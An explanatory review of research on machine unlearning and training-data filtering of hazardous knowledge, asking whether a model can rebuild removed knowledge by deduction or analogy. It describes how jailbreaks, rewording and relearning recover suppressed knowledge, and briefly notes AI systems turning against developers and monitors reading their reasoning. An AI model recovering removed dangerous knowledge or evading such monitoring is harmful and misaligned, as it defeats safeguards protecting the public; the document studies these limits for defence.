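# Can dangerous knowledge removed from a language model be rebuilt by analogy from what remains?

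## Removing knowledge from a language model, and how it can return

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge but keeps the rest. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. It stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights, and nobody can look up a single fact among them and delete it. Researchers first studied unlearning for privacy, so that a company could honour a person's request to be forgotten without retraining its model from scratch. More recently, they have applied it to hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

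Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that if the dangerous knowledge were removed, even a jailbroken model could not output it.

A model stripped of a hazardous topic still knows the science around it and can reason. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that such a model may rebuild the missing capability from harmless parts. Their argument rests on the difference between knowledge, which consists of fairly self-contained facts that a developer can list in a dataset, and capability, which comes from many facts and skills working together. Most of those facts and skills are harmless, so no list of dangerous documents covers the capability. If models can rebuild capabilities this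 way, especially by analogy with a neighbouring subject, removal protects much less than it seems to.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning usually takes the form of a short extra round of training. The developer collects a forget set, the examples whose knowledge should go, and a retain set, the examples whose knowledge should stay. Training adjusts a model's weights so as to lower a number called the loss. For unlearning the loss has two parts, which Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) write as follows in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*:

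L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

L_forget falls as the model does worse on the forget set, L_retain falls as it does better on the retain set, and λ sets the weight on retention. The two goals do not always conflict. In one experiment that Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) discuss in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, raising the weight on retention at first improved both forgetting and general performance, and only later began to hurt forgetting.

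Methods differ mainly in what they use for L_forget. The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to the text it reads, and gradient ascent reverses the procedure to lower that probability for the forget set. It has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that an example the model has already forgotten keeps changing the weights as much as before, so the model moves further from its original state. General performance soon drops to nothing and the output becomes gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

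Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), reduces each example's effect on training as the model becomes less likely to give that answer. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss is the average of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where β is a constant that the developer picks. Differentiating this shows that each example's gradient is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start, r and the multiplier are both 1, so NPO begins exactly as gradient ascent does. With β at 0.1, the multiplier has dropped to about 0.18 when the answer is ten billion times less likely. That drop in probability is less extreme than it sounds, since the probability of a long answer is a product over all its words. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, the model moves towards collapse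 exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, targets a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer. At one chosen layer, RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random direction, scaled up so far that later layers cannot use them. It keeps the activations for retain-set text close to the original model's. RMU changes only the weights of that layer and the two before it.

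On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU reduced accuracy on hazardous-biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but scores fell steeply on its virology and computer-security questions, which are close to the targeted knowledge. Li and colleagues also conceded that, because RMU changes so few layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

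Data filtering removes the chosen material from the dataset before training, so the model never learns from it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain that filtering is cleaner than unlearning because a developer can search a dataset and delete from it, but can't do the same with a model. However, training is expensive, and a developer who finds a gap in the filter afterwards must either repeat it or fall back on unlearning. Filtering also works on documents, so it can miss knowledge that is a pattern spread over thousands of them, none of which looks objectionable.

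### The retraining ideal

Researchers usually judge unlearning against filtering too. They want the unlearned model to behave as if it had been trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Because training involves chance, Xu and colleagues define the strict version, exact unlearning, as producing the same distribution of possible models as retraining would. Matching the retrained model's answers on a list of prompts is not enough to meet this definition. Retraining a large model for every request is far too expensive, and most methods for language models only approximate exact unlearning.

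Some cannot reach it even in principle. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained copies of the same model on the same four datasets in different orders, then made every copy unlearn the same dataset. The copies came apart within a few steps, and the damage to their accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by over 20% from one order to another. A method that looks only at the forget set has no access to the order of training, so it cannot arrive at the retrained model from every starting point. (Methods that also use a retain set fall outside this result.)

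Even a model retrained without the unwanted data, which is the ideal form of removal, can still generalise from what remains. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model may produce a phone number deleted from its training data by drawing on what it has learned about other phone numbers. They also describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Its training data held no unlicensed studio images of Mickey Mouse, but it draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the data included holiday photographs that people had taken at Disney World and shared.

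The filter was too narrow, because those photographs contain the mouse. But to widen it, the developer would have to decide whether to remove costumes, then other cartoon mice, and each extension would remove more material that nobody wanted to lose. A model can fully meet the retraining ideal and still produce what its developer meant to remove.

### What the benchmarks measure

Much of the evidence on unlearning comes from three benchmarks, of which only the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) deals with hazardous knowledge. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A public test of dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so Li and colleagues had experts write questions about material that leads up to the dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms a component of it, and then remove anything sensitive. The test relies on the assumption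 that a model that fails these questions also lacks the dangerous knowledge. Some support comes from *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the first release, which reports that unlearning the public material also removed knowledge that the experts had tested with questions too hazardous to publish.

Li and colleagues note that a model with a high WMDP score may still be harmless, because it may lack the reasoning to combine what it knows. WMDP therefore tests knowledge but not the reasoning that reconstruction would require. It also provides no model retrained without the hazardous material for comparison. A score near 25%, the level expected from random guessing, counts as successful removal, although a model that had never read anything hazardous might score higher by eliminating implausible options.

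*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 invented authors, so the facts to be removed are harmless and new to the model. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author. Researchers train a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the facts enter only through this brief training, it takes little compute to train a reference model that never saw the forgotten authors. TOFU statistically compares the reference model with the one made to forget, using the probabilities each assigns to true and false answers.

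Inventing the authors also keeps the facts isolated, though this took some care. In a trial set, GPT-4 gave most of the invented authors birth years in the 1970s, especially 1975. A model that remembered some of them could have guessed the birth years of the rest. The final version spreads out such attributes by fixing them in advance.

The third benchmark, *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), uses real text, namely BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, and judges unlearning by six criteria. Three test whether the model can continue a removed passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider can detect that the text was ever in the training data. The other three cover the model's remaining performance and how a method copes with larger forget sets and successive removal requests. For Harry Potter, the retain set consists of fan-written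 encyclopedia pages about the same books, so the model has to forget the novels while keeping long descriptions of their world. This is close to the situation that matters for reconstruction, but *MUSE* does not test whether the model can rebuild the novels from those descriptions.

WMDP, MUSE and TOFU mainly test direct recall, with one question for each stored answer. According to a comparison in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), WMDP and MUSE do not test reasoning that chains several facts together, and TOFU does so only to a limited extent. The paper mentions a model that would have passed a test of direct recall because, after unlearning, it can no longer give Tom Cruise's nationality, but it can still name the continent his country is on.

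### Three ways back

Knowledge removed from a language model can return in three ways. First, unlearning may suppress an answer while leaving the underlying knowledge in the weights. This leftover knowledge is residue, and rewording the question or training the model further may bring it out. Researchers call recovery through further training relearning. Second, someone may give the knowledge back to the model in the prompt or through a search tool, which is resupply. Third, the model may work the knowledge out anew from other things it still knows, which is reconstruction.

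Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate resupply with an example about animals. Suppose that a model has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", and that its developer removes "tiger" perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to describe zebras. If a user then types that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers as before. Exact unlearning does not prevent this, because a model that was never trained on the word can use the definition equally well. The example also shows that the boundary between resupply and reconstruction is not sharp, because the user supplies one line and the model fills in the rest from what it already has.

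Reconstruction comes in several forms. Suppose developers have erased Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method for finding the shortest route from one town to every other town on a map, from a model. The algorithm keeps a provisional distance for each town. It repeatedly picks the nearest town whose distance is not yet final, makes that distance final, and uses it to improve the distances of the neighbours. Later, the model writes out the algorithm with no residue left in its weights and no help in the prompt.

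The model may have deduced the procedure from a fact it retained, that no road has a negative length. Any other route to the nearest unsettled town would have to pass through another unsettled town at least as far away and then go on from there, so it could not be shorter. The nearest town's provisional distance must therefore be final, and the procedure follows. To prevent this deduction, a developer would need what researchers call deep unlearning, which removes a fact together with enough supporting facts that the model can no longer deduce it.

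A model could also infer the algorithm from scattered hints. Its training data may have included solved exercises in which towns always get their final distances in order of nearness, and a passing remark that some method fails when lengths are negative. The algorithm fits all of these hints, even though no document states it. Drawing a conclusion from training material that is absent from the prompt is called out-of-context reasoning. A filter that looks for descriptions of the algorithm would not remove any of these hints.

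Analogy applies a pattern of relations from a domain the model knows (the source) to another domain (the target). Here the source could be Prim's algorithm, which connects all the towns with the least total length of cable. It starts at one town and repeatedly adds the outside town closest to any town already in the network. Most of Dijkstra's algorithm is this same pattern of growing outwards and always taking the nearest town next.

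Prim's rule is almost enough, but it measures distance from the network, and the new problem needs distance from the starting town. Suppose the roads are 2 from A to B, 2 from B to C and 3 from A to C. Prim's network joins A to C through B, a trip of 4, although the direct road is only 3. To reconstruct a method by analogy, a model has to identify a similar method and also the part of it that doesn't fit the new problem.

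### Telling them apart

Residue requires better unlearning and resupply requires checks on prompts and tools, while reconstruction would force developers to remove much more or to rely on something other than removal. But the observation is the same in all these cases, since a removed answer reappears, and most of the dispute is about which of them an experiment has shown.

Resupply is the easiest to exclude. Switch off search, take everything relevant out of the prompt, and see whether the answer still comes.

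Knowledge left after unlearning shows most clearly in facts that nobody could infer. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) count the answer to a question as removed only if the unlearned weights U(θ) share no information with the answer Y, or I(U(θ), Y) = 0. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and after unlearning, the weights should not reveal whether the year was 1948 or 1949.

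Deeb and Roger unlearn a set of mutually independent facts, retrain the model on some of them, and then test it on the others. The retraining teaches nothing about the facts held back, so if those return, they were still in the weights. Because the facts are independent, the test can't show whether a model could reconstruct removed knowledge from what remains. Deeb and Roger limit their definition to answers that are practically impossible to guess, such as a founding date, whereas an algorithm has reasons behind every step and so may be possible to work out.

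Testing for reconstruction requires the opposite design, a model that never had the knowledge. If a model trained on filtered data produces it unaided, leftover knowledge cannot be the explanation, provided that the filter caught everything (the holiday photographs of Mickey Mouse show how a filter can miss things). Where such a model is too expensive, researchers use one that has unlearned the knowledge, but then a success is ambiguous because some of the old knowledge may have survived. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues, who erased Dijkstra's algorithm from a model and asked for it again, treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper bound on reinvention. A failure is more informative, as long as unlearning has not damaged the model's ability to program. Zhao and colleagues check this by giving the model the algorithm's steps as hints and seeing whether it can then write working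 code.

Another test is to erase the knowledge the model may have reasoned from. If researchers also erase Prim's algorithm, a model that relied on the analogy should do worse at finding Dijkstra's, while a model that drew on residue should do about as well as before. Erasing the solved exercises would test for induction in the same way, and erasing the facts about road lengths would test for deduction. The results could mislead if related algorithms share internal representations, a form of entanglement, because erasing one can then damage whatever is left of the other.

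## The case that removed knowledge can be rebuilt from what remains

The simplest argument for this view is that the remaining facts may imply the removed one. Suppose a model has learned that Anna is Ben's mother (A) and that Ben is Clara's father (B), which together imply that Anna is Clara's grandmother (C). If a developer removes C but leaves A and B, a model that can reason will infer C the next time someone asks. Retraining the model from scratch on text that never mentions C would not prevent this.

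Unlearning removes a fact from what a model retains, but the fact may still follow from what remains. To keep the model from inferring it, the developer also has to interfere with facts that were supposed to stay. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model that seemed to have lost the fact that the company Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto, but still linked Oxford to a second company and that company to the building.

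### Trying to block the inference

The developer could also remove A or B, but that would erase a harmless fact someone may need, such as who Ben's mother is. If C also follows from other facts, such as Clara having a birthday card signed "Grandma Anna", the developer has to remove a premise from each separate derivation, and more harmless knowledge is lost.

The developer could instead remove the model's ability to infer, but the model would then be of little use to anyone. The rule that a father's mother is a grandmother applies to every family, and a model without general rules like this could not follow a legal argument or find a bug in a program.

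The remaining option is a model that reasons normally about everything except A and B. The usual training in effect pushes the model toward this whenever C is in the forget set and A and B are in the retain set. Critics of unlearning doubt that it works reliably. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and the grandmother rule is simpler than the same rule with an exception for Clara. They therefore expect that either a reworded prompt or a little further training will bypass the exception, or the exception will spread and damage the model's reasoning about other families.

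This is the weakest step in the argument. A preference for simple functions is only a tendency, and language models learn exceptions, such as writing "went" rather than "goed". But "went" appears constantly in a model's training text, whereas the developer has to teach the exception for Clara in a short extra round of training, and it has to hold however the question is phrased. The exception also doesn't stop a user from asking the model who Ben's mother is, then who his daughter is, and drawing the conclusion themselves.

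### Do models draw such conclusions?

The argument assumes that models combine the things they know. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) provides some evidence that they do. Researchers trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the distances between a place called "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No training example named the place, but the trained model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about its food without writing out any reasoning. However, the training data included about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, and a careful filter might leave far fewer hints. The researchers also found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

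Combining two separate facts, as in Clara's case, proved harder. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models trained on invented facts could recall each fact perfectly but did no better than chance at combining two of them without written reasoning. Models do better with facts from their ordinary training, and they are improving. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of these two-step questions correctly, and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-step questions correctly, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

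These tests make the model answer immediately. Current models routinely reason in writing before they answer, so they can state A, state B and then conclude C. The assumption therefore looks safe for short chains, but it is less safe when nothing in the question indicates which facts to combine. A question about Anna and Clara leads directly to Ben, but a request for help with a complex task doesn't name the dozens of facts the model would have to combine.

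### From facts to capabilities

For most hazardous capabilities, nobody can write down A and B. Barez and colleagues argue that a capability draws on too many facts and skills for any forget set to cover it. Many of those skills also have good uses. Programmers need to understand how programs fail in order to write secure code, and attackers need the same understanding. A counsellor comforting someone in a crisis has to know what makes people vulnerable, and so does a manipulator. Even following instructions accurately is useful for both good and bad purposes. This dual-use argument rules out removing A or B in practice, because they are what make the model useful. Barez and colleagues add that removal can make a model less safe, because one that has lost its detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations.

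The dual-use argument holds without reconstruction if the skills a model retains are already enough to do harm. But the argument does not establish how much of a dangerous task is general skill and how much is specialised detail that ordinary users do not need. The more of the task is specialised detail, the more a developer can remove with little loss to ordinary users, and the more the argument depends on the model working that detail out again.

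Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on limiting what AI models can do, think that a large model may be able to resynthesise removed knowledge "by composing remaining fundamental concepts". In support they cite Shumailov and colleagues, whose tiger example shows that a model can use a missing link once someone supplies it, but not that the model would find the link unaided. Barez and colleagues also argue that models could rebuild removed knowledge, but offer no experiment of their own. The case that models can rebuild capabilities, as opposed to single facts, so far rests on plausibility.

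### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "unlearning", which Bogen and colleagues use for two different goals. Removal keeps chosen data out of training, either by filtering it out beforehand or by retraining without it. Suppression makes a trained model, or the system around it, less likely to output certain content, for example through further training or an output filter. Most unlearning methods for generative models aim at suppression, and Bogen and colleagues consider them closer to alignment (training that shapes how a model behaves) than to forgetting.

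Neither goal covers the inference from A and B to C. Even if the developer removes every document about C, C can survive as a pattern across the remaining data. Bogen and colleagues call such a pattern latent information. Suppression can target it, but only makes the unwanted output less likely.

In one privacy example, a company retrains its model from scratch without one person's data but keeps the data of many similar people. A user then enters the person's address and a few demographic details, and the model infers something sensitive about their health. The user supplied part of the information, but not the conclusion. The company removed exactly what it was asked to remove. To stop the model itself from making the inference, it would have to remove the similar people's data too.

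The same problem arises with dangerous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model could derive some of it from school chemistry, and that removing all of school chemistry to prevent this would go too far. They compare the hope for a model that can do "everything but X" with an older hope about computers, which Ed Felten called the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer. Nobody has found a simple way to build a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones, and single-purpose devices such as toasters are safer in this respect but far less useful.

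### What can still be removed

Those who argue that a model can rebuild C from A and B accept that unlearning can work for isolated facts, such as private details, rare names and obscure copyrighted texts, and for clusters of facts with few connections to anything else. If nothing in K implies C, deleting C is enough. Barez and colleagues similarly regard privacy and legal compliance as the most viable use of unlearning, because the developer knows which data must be removed.

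A private fact can still be connected to other knowledge, as the health example shows. How much a developer can remove therefore depends on how densely connected the knowledge is, which varies by subject. The critics believe that much of the world's knowledge is tightly connected, but they have not measured this. Siddiqui and colleagues expect models to re-derive knowledge, but they still recommend removal as one safeguard among several because it makes misuse harder.

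### From deduction to analogy

Deduction requires the premises themselves, but an analogy can start from a different subject. If models can reason well by analogy, they might rebuild even a cluster of knowledge that has no factual links to the rest, and removal would then work for less knowledge than the critics concede. Developers could still remove facts that nobody could infer, such as founding dates.

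Barez and colleagues write about recombining knowledge and Siddiqui and colleagues about composing it, and neither group sets out an argument from analogy. Extending their case in this way requires five premises:

1. The model retains a source whose relations resemble those of the removed knowledge.
2. The model thinks of this source when it faces the problem.
3. It matches the parts of the source to the right parts of the target.
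4. It corrects the details in which the two differ.
5. The model or its user can notice when the result is wrong.

The critics defend only the premise about a retained source, and only in part. The dual-use argument gives developers a reason to keep much related knowledge, but that knowledge is not always similar in structure to what was removed. For example, a history of road-building is related to the problem of finding the shortest route between towns, but it contains no method for solving it. Prim's algorithm, which connects towns with the least cable, contains most of the method needed.

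The model may not think of the right source for an analogy, and research on people gives some reason to question whether it will. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, review studies in which people preferred analogies based on shared relations but were influenced by superficial resemblance when searching their memory. Prim's algorithm should be easy to recall here, since both problems are about towns and distances. A source from a distant subject would be harder to find. Recall also depends on how the source is stored. Someone studying the atom may think of the solar system if they remember it as small things circling a central one, but may not if they remember it as bodies held together by gravity. A language model has read more than any person, which gives it more possible sources but also more to search through.

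The critics also take the matching and the correction for granted, as part of general reasoning ability. In Petersen and colleagues' account, a good match pairs the parts one to one as far as possible and is guided by the purpose of the comparison. Between Prim's algorithm and Dijkstra's, the removed method for finding shortest routes, the purpose is exactly what changes. It helps to restate both methods in the same form, a step that researchers call re-representation. Each method gives every outside town v a score and adds the town with the lowest:

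Prim: score(v) = min over u of w(u, v)

Dijkstra: score(v) = min over u of [d(u) + w(u, v)]

Here u ranges over the towns already added, w(u, v) is the length of the direct link between u and v, and d(u) is the distance from the starting town to u. In this form the methods differ only in the term d(u). A model that maps everything else correctly but leaves out d(u) will produce a program that runs but gives some travellers the wrong route.

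A valid deduction from true premises can't go wrong in this way, so the argument about A and B didn't need a premise about noticing errors. For analogy, this premise may matter most. Suppose a model has a 50% chance at each of three steps, finding the source, matching it correctly and making the correction, so that one attempt in eight succeeds. If someone can recognise a right answer, 18 independent attempts give a 91% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since a model that overlooks a source once will probably overlook it again. Without a check, seven answers in eight are wrong and no one can tell which are right.

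Whether a model can check its analogy depends on the subject. A model that can run code can test a route-finding program on small maps by listing every possible route and comparing the lengths. In drug discovery, Bogen and colleagues note that an AI system cannot determine on its own whether the molecules it proposes are safe for people, because that takes laboratory work and clinical trials. The model therefore can't find out through further reasoning alone whether its analogy in that field was a good one.

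## The case that dangerous knowledge can be kept out

A model that has lost Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route between two towns, may be able to work it out again, because the algorithm follows from facts that hold for all roads. But if the model has lost the map, it can't recover it by reasoning, because someone has to measure how long each road is.

The case for removal is that much dangerous knowledge consists of specific results that researchers found by experiment, often after many failures. The general principles of the field would have been compatible with many other results. If so, a developer can leave the principles in a model and keep the results out.

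### Details that reasoning cannot supply

Information theory makes this precise. Let Y be the removed detail and K everything the model retains. Whatever the model concludes by reasoning is a function of K, written f(K), perhaps with some random choices mixed in. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality,

I(Y; f(K)) ≤ I(Y; K)

where I again measures the information that two quantities share. Reasoning can bring out what K already implies about Y, but it can't add to it. For Dijkstra's algorithm this offers no protection, because K implies the whole algorithm. For the length of a particular road, K may give only a rough range, and longer reasoning will not narrow it any further.

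Analogy has the same limit. Maps of Norway and Chile show the same kinds of relations, such as roads joining towns and lengths adding up along a route, but a map of Norway doesn't give the distance between any two towns in Chile.

Each missing detail also lowers the chance of getting the whole task right. Suppose a task depends on 20 independent details and the model has four plausible options for each. Blind guessing gets all 20 right about once in a trillion attempts. If general knowledge lets the model choose correctly 90% of the time, it still gets all 20 right in only 12% of attempts, with no indication of which choices are wrong in the rest. But 12% is not negligible if someone can test the results quickly and cheaply, so the argument is strongest where testing is slow or expensive. It also assumes that the model can't search the literature or run experiments, since either would provide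 information from outside K.

Some fields contain more dangerous knowledge that is hard to rediscover than others. Roger (2024), in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, sorts knowledge by how hard it would be for a model to rediscover. He considers biology, and virology in particular, very hard to rediscover from scratch. He is concerned about AI systems that turn against their developers as well as people who misuse them, and he puts most facts about a model's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it, in the same group as biology.

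Roger thinks a model could probably rediscover other things with enough thought, including known types of software vulnerability and strategies for persuading people. He would still remove them, because current models do their long reasoning in writing, and a model that had to rediscover a type of vulnerability would leave a record that a monitoring system could catch. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, make a similar argument about very capable models.

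Roger accepts that removal does not solve the dual-use problem. He also accepts that it cannot stop a model from rediscovering some of what was removed, and he expects models to be able to rediscover more as they improve. He wrote this in October 2024, and models have since become much better at reasoning. That weakens his case about software vulnerabilities more than his case about biology, because better reasoning doesn't replace the measurements that biology requires.

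### Training a model without the knowledge

Roger thought that filtering out enough data to stop a large model from guessing the forbidden facts might be very hard to do without also harming its performance in neighbouring subjects. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* for the biology part of WMDP. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numerical weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and worked questions.

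The strong filter drops any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the last phase. The filter is crude on purpose. On a set of labelled documents, it caught 98% of the relevant ones, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. A weaker version sends flagged documents from the last phase to a second, more careful classifier, and removes only 4.96% of that phase's documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

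Scores on WMDP can overstate what a model knows, because a model can often guess the answers. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers therefore made a version without the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly. In another version, the model never sees the options together. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable as its choice.

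| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Questions that resist guessing | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models scored lower only because the filter had removed practice questions in the same format. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 100,000 additional multiple-choice questions, excluding any that the filter flagged. Both models gained about two percentage points on the guess-resistant questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

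### Filtered models as a check on reconstruction

Models trained on filtered data are the cleanest test of reconstruction because they contain no remnants of removed knowledge. Any score above chance must come from inference, guessing or documents the filter missed.

With the options hidden, the strongly filtered model scored at chance. Its training data still contained much ordinary science, but it showed no sign of using this to work out the missing facts. However, the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on the same test, so there was little for filtering to remove.

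The result is less clear when the model can see the answer options. On the guess-resistant questions, the unfiltered model scores 18 points above chance and the strongly filtered one scores 10 points above it, so filtering removed only about half of the margin. Some of the remaining margin probably comes from guessing, since a question stayed in the set if at least one of the three test models failed to guess it. Some may come from documents the filter missed. The rest could be real inference, because a model with general knowledge of biology can reason about the four options. The scores aren't enough to separate these explanations. In real use, though, the model isn't given a short list that includes the right answer.

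*Under the Influence* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with multiple-choice scores. It compares models trained with and without the text that supports particular everyday facts. In the Wikipedia experiment, 3,221 facts had enough supporting text to count, and the full model had learned only 261 that the filtered one had not. For some kinds of fact, filtering even improved the score, apparently because answers to different questions interfere with one another in the test. The full model had few correct answers to lose, since it got only 13.4% of the whole test right, but a filtered model can still keep its score without having reconstructed anything.

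The check also leaves out the conditions in which reconstruction is most likely. O'Brien and colleagues' models are small and score lower than other open models of similar size. They were not trained as chatbots, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. WMDP tests recall, not the assembly of a capability from many parts. The result is good evidence that a small model does not fill in the missing facts by itself as it learns the rest of biology, but it leaves open whether a much stronger model could work them out over many pages of reasoning.

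O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked here when it has disappointed elsewhere. When other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. Rudeness needs no special information, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that filtering will work for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of documents. This is the same distinction as between the map and the algorithm.

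### Do larger models fill the gap?

So far, researchers have found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow. If neighbouring knowledge were enough to rebuild what a filter removes, one would expect the gap to shrink, because larger models generally learn more from the same text.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Some filters removed whole documents, and others only the medical words and phrases within them. Filtering within documents matters because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for example, learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence.

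An ordinary model would need only about one-thirtieth as much computing to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with document filtering. It would need less than one seven-thousandth as much to match the largest model trained with the medical words themselves removed. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

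The same experiments bear on Barez and colleagues' worry that a model without dangerous knowledge may fail to recognise danger. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen the medical words refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. It seems to have learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to refuse a whole subject. The filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train them to answer questions about some branches and refuse the others.

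An alternative to filtering is to keep the medical text in the training data and train the model throughout to do worse on it. *DETER* (2026) compares this suppression with filtering. Removing medical words caught up with suppression sooner in a model of about 1 billion parameters than in one half that size. This may be because a larger model has room to keep medical knowledge despite suppression, but can't learn it from text that was removed.

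The most direct evidence on neighbouring knowledge comes from protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out viral proteins lowered performance on them but barely changed performance on other proteins. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on viral proteins grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster.

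Filtered models improved somewhat on the removed proteins as they grew, so part of the ability carried over from what remained. On one of three tests, they made about 36% of the gain that unfiltered models made (with a wide margin of error, from 13% to 60%), compared with 99% on other proteins. But when Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viral proteins, the damage stayed mostly within those families, and data from related families was a poor substitute. They conclude that the models depended on data from a family to become good at it.

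This result is evidence against easy reconstruction from closely related material, where analogy should be easiest. It is weaker evidence about reconstruction by reasoning, because a protein model fills in missing parts of a sequence and can't write out an argument, compare two cases or check a conclusion. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

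The trend could reverse in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that a filter misses. To a developer, this would look much like reconstruction, though strictly it would not be, because the model would have seen the material.

### When the filter misses something

One response to missed documents is to decide in advance where in the network the unwanted knowledge will go, and delete that part later. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on it by reserving a small share of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject. Training then treats text in three ways:

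- Text that a classifier has flagged changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text that is clearly harmless trains the other parameters while the reserved ones are switched off.
- Text without a clear label trains everything.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The method tolerates missed documents because the reserved part of the model specialises in the unwanted subject early in training, and then absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled documents on that subject too. Shilov and colleagues measured this with children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With a filter,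 the model would have learned from all the Spanish text that was missed. The leak was smaller in larger models, though the largest in this experiment had only 64 million parameters.

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of other knowledge, their method removed more biology than filtering did, even when the filter also took out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. This would be expected if articles on those subjects contain some biology. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance.

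Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters, with a separate removable module for each of several subjects. A developer could then give trusted researchers a version that includes a module and give everyone else a version without it. One training run produces five such versions at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. These versions performed much like filtered models. Here too, the gap on removed subjects widened as models grew, while performance on retained subjects fell little.

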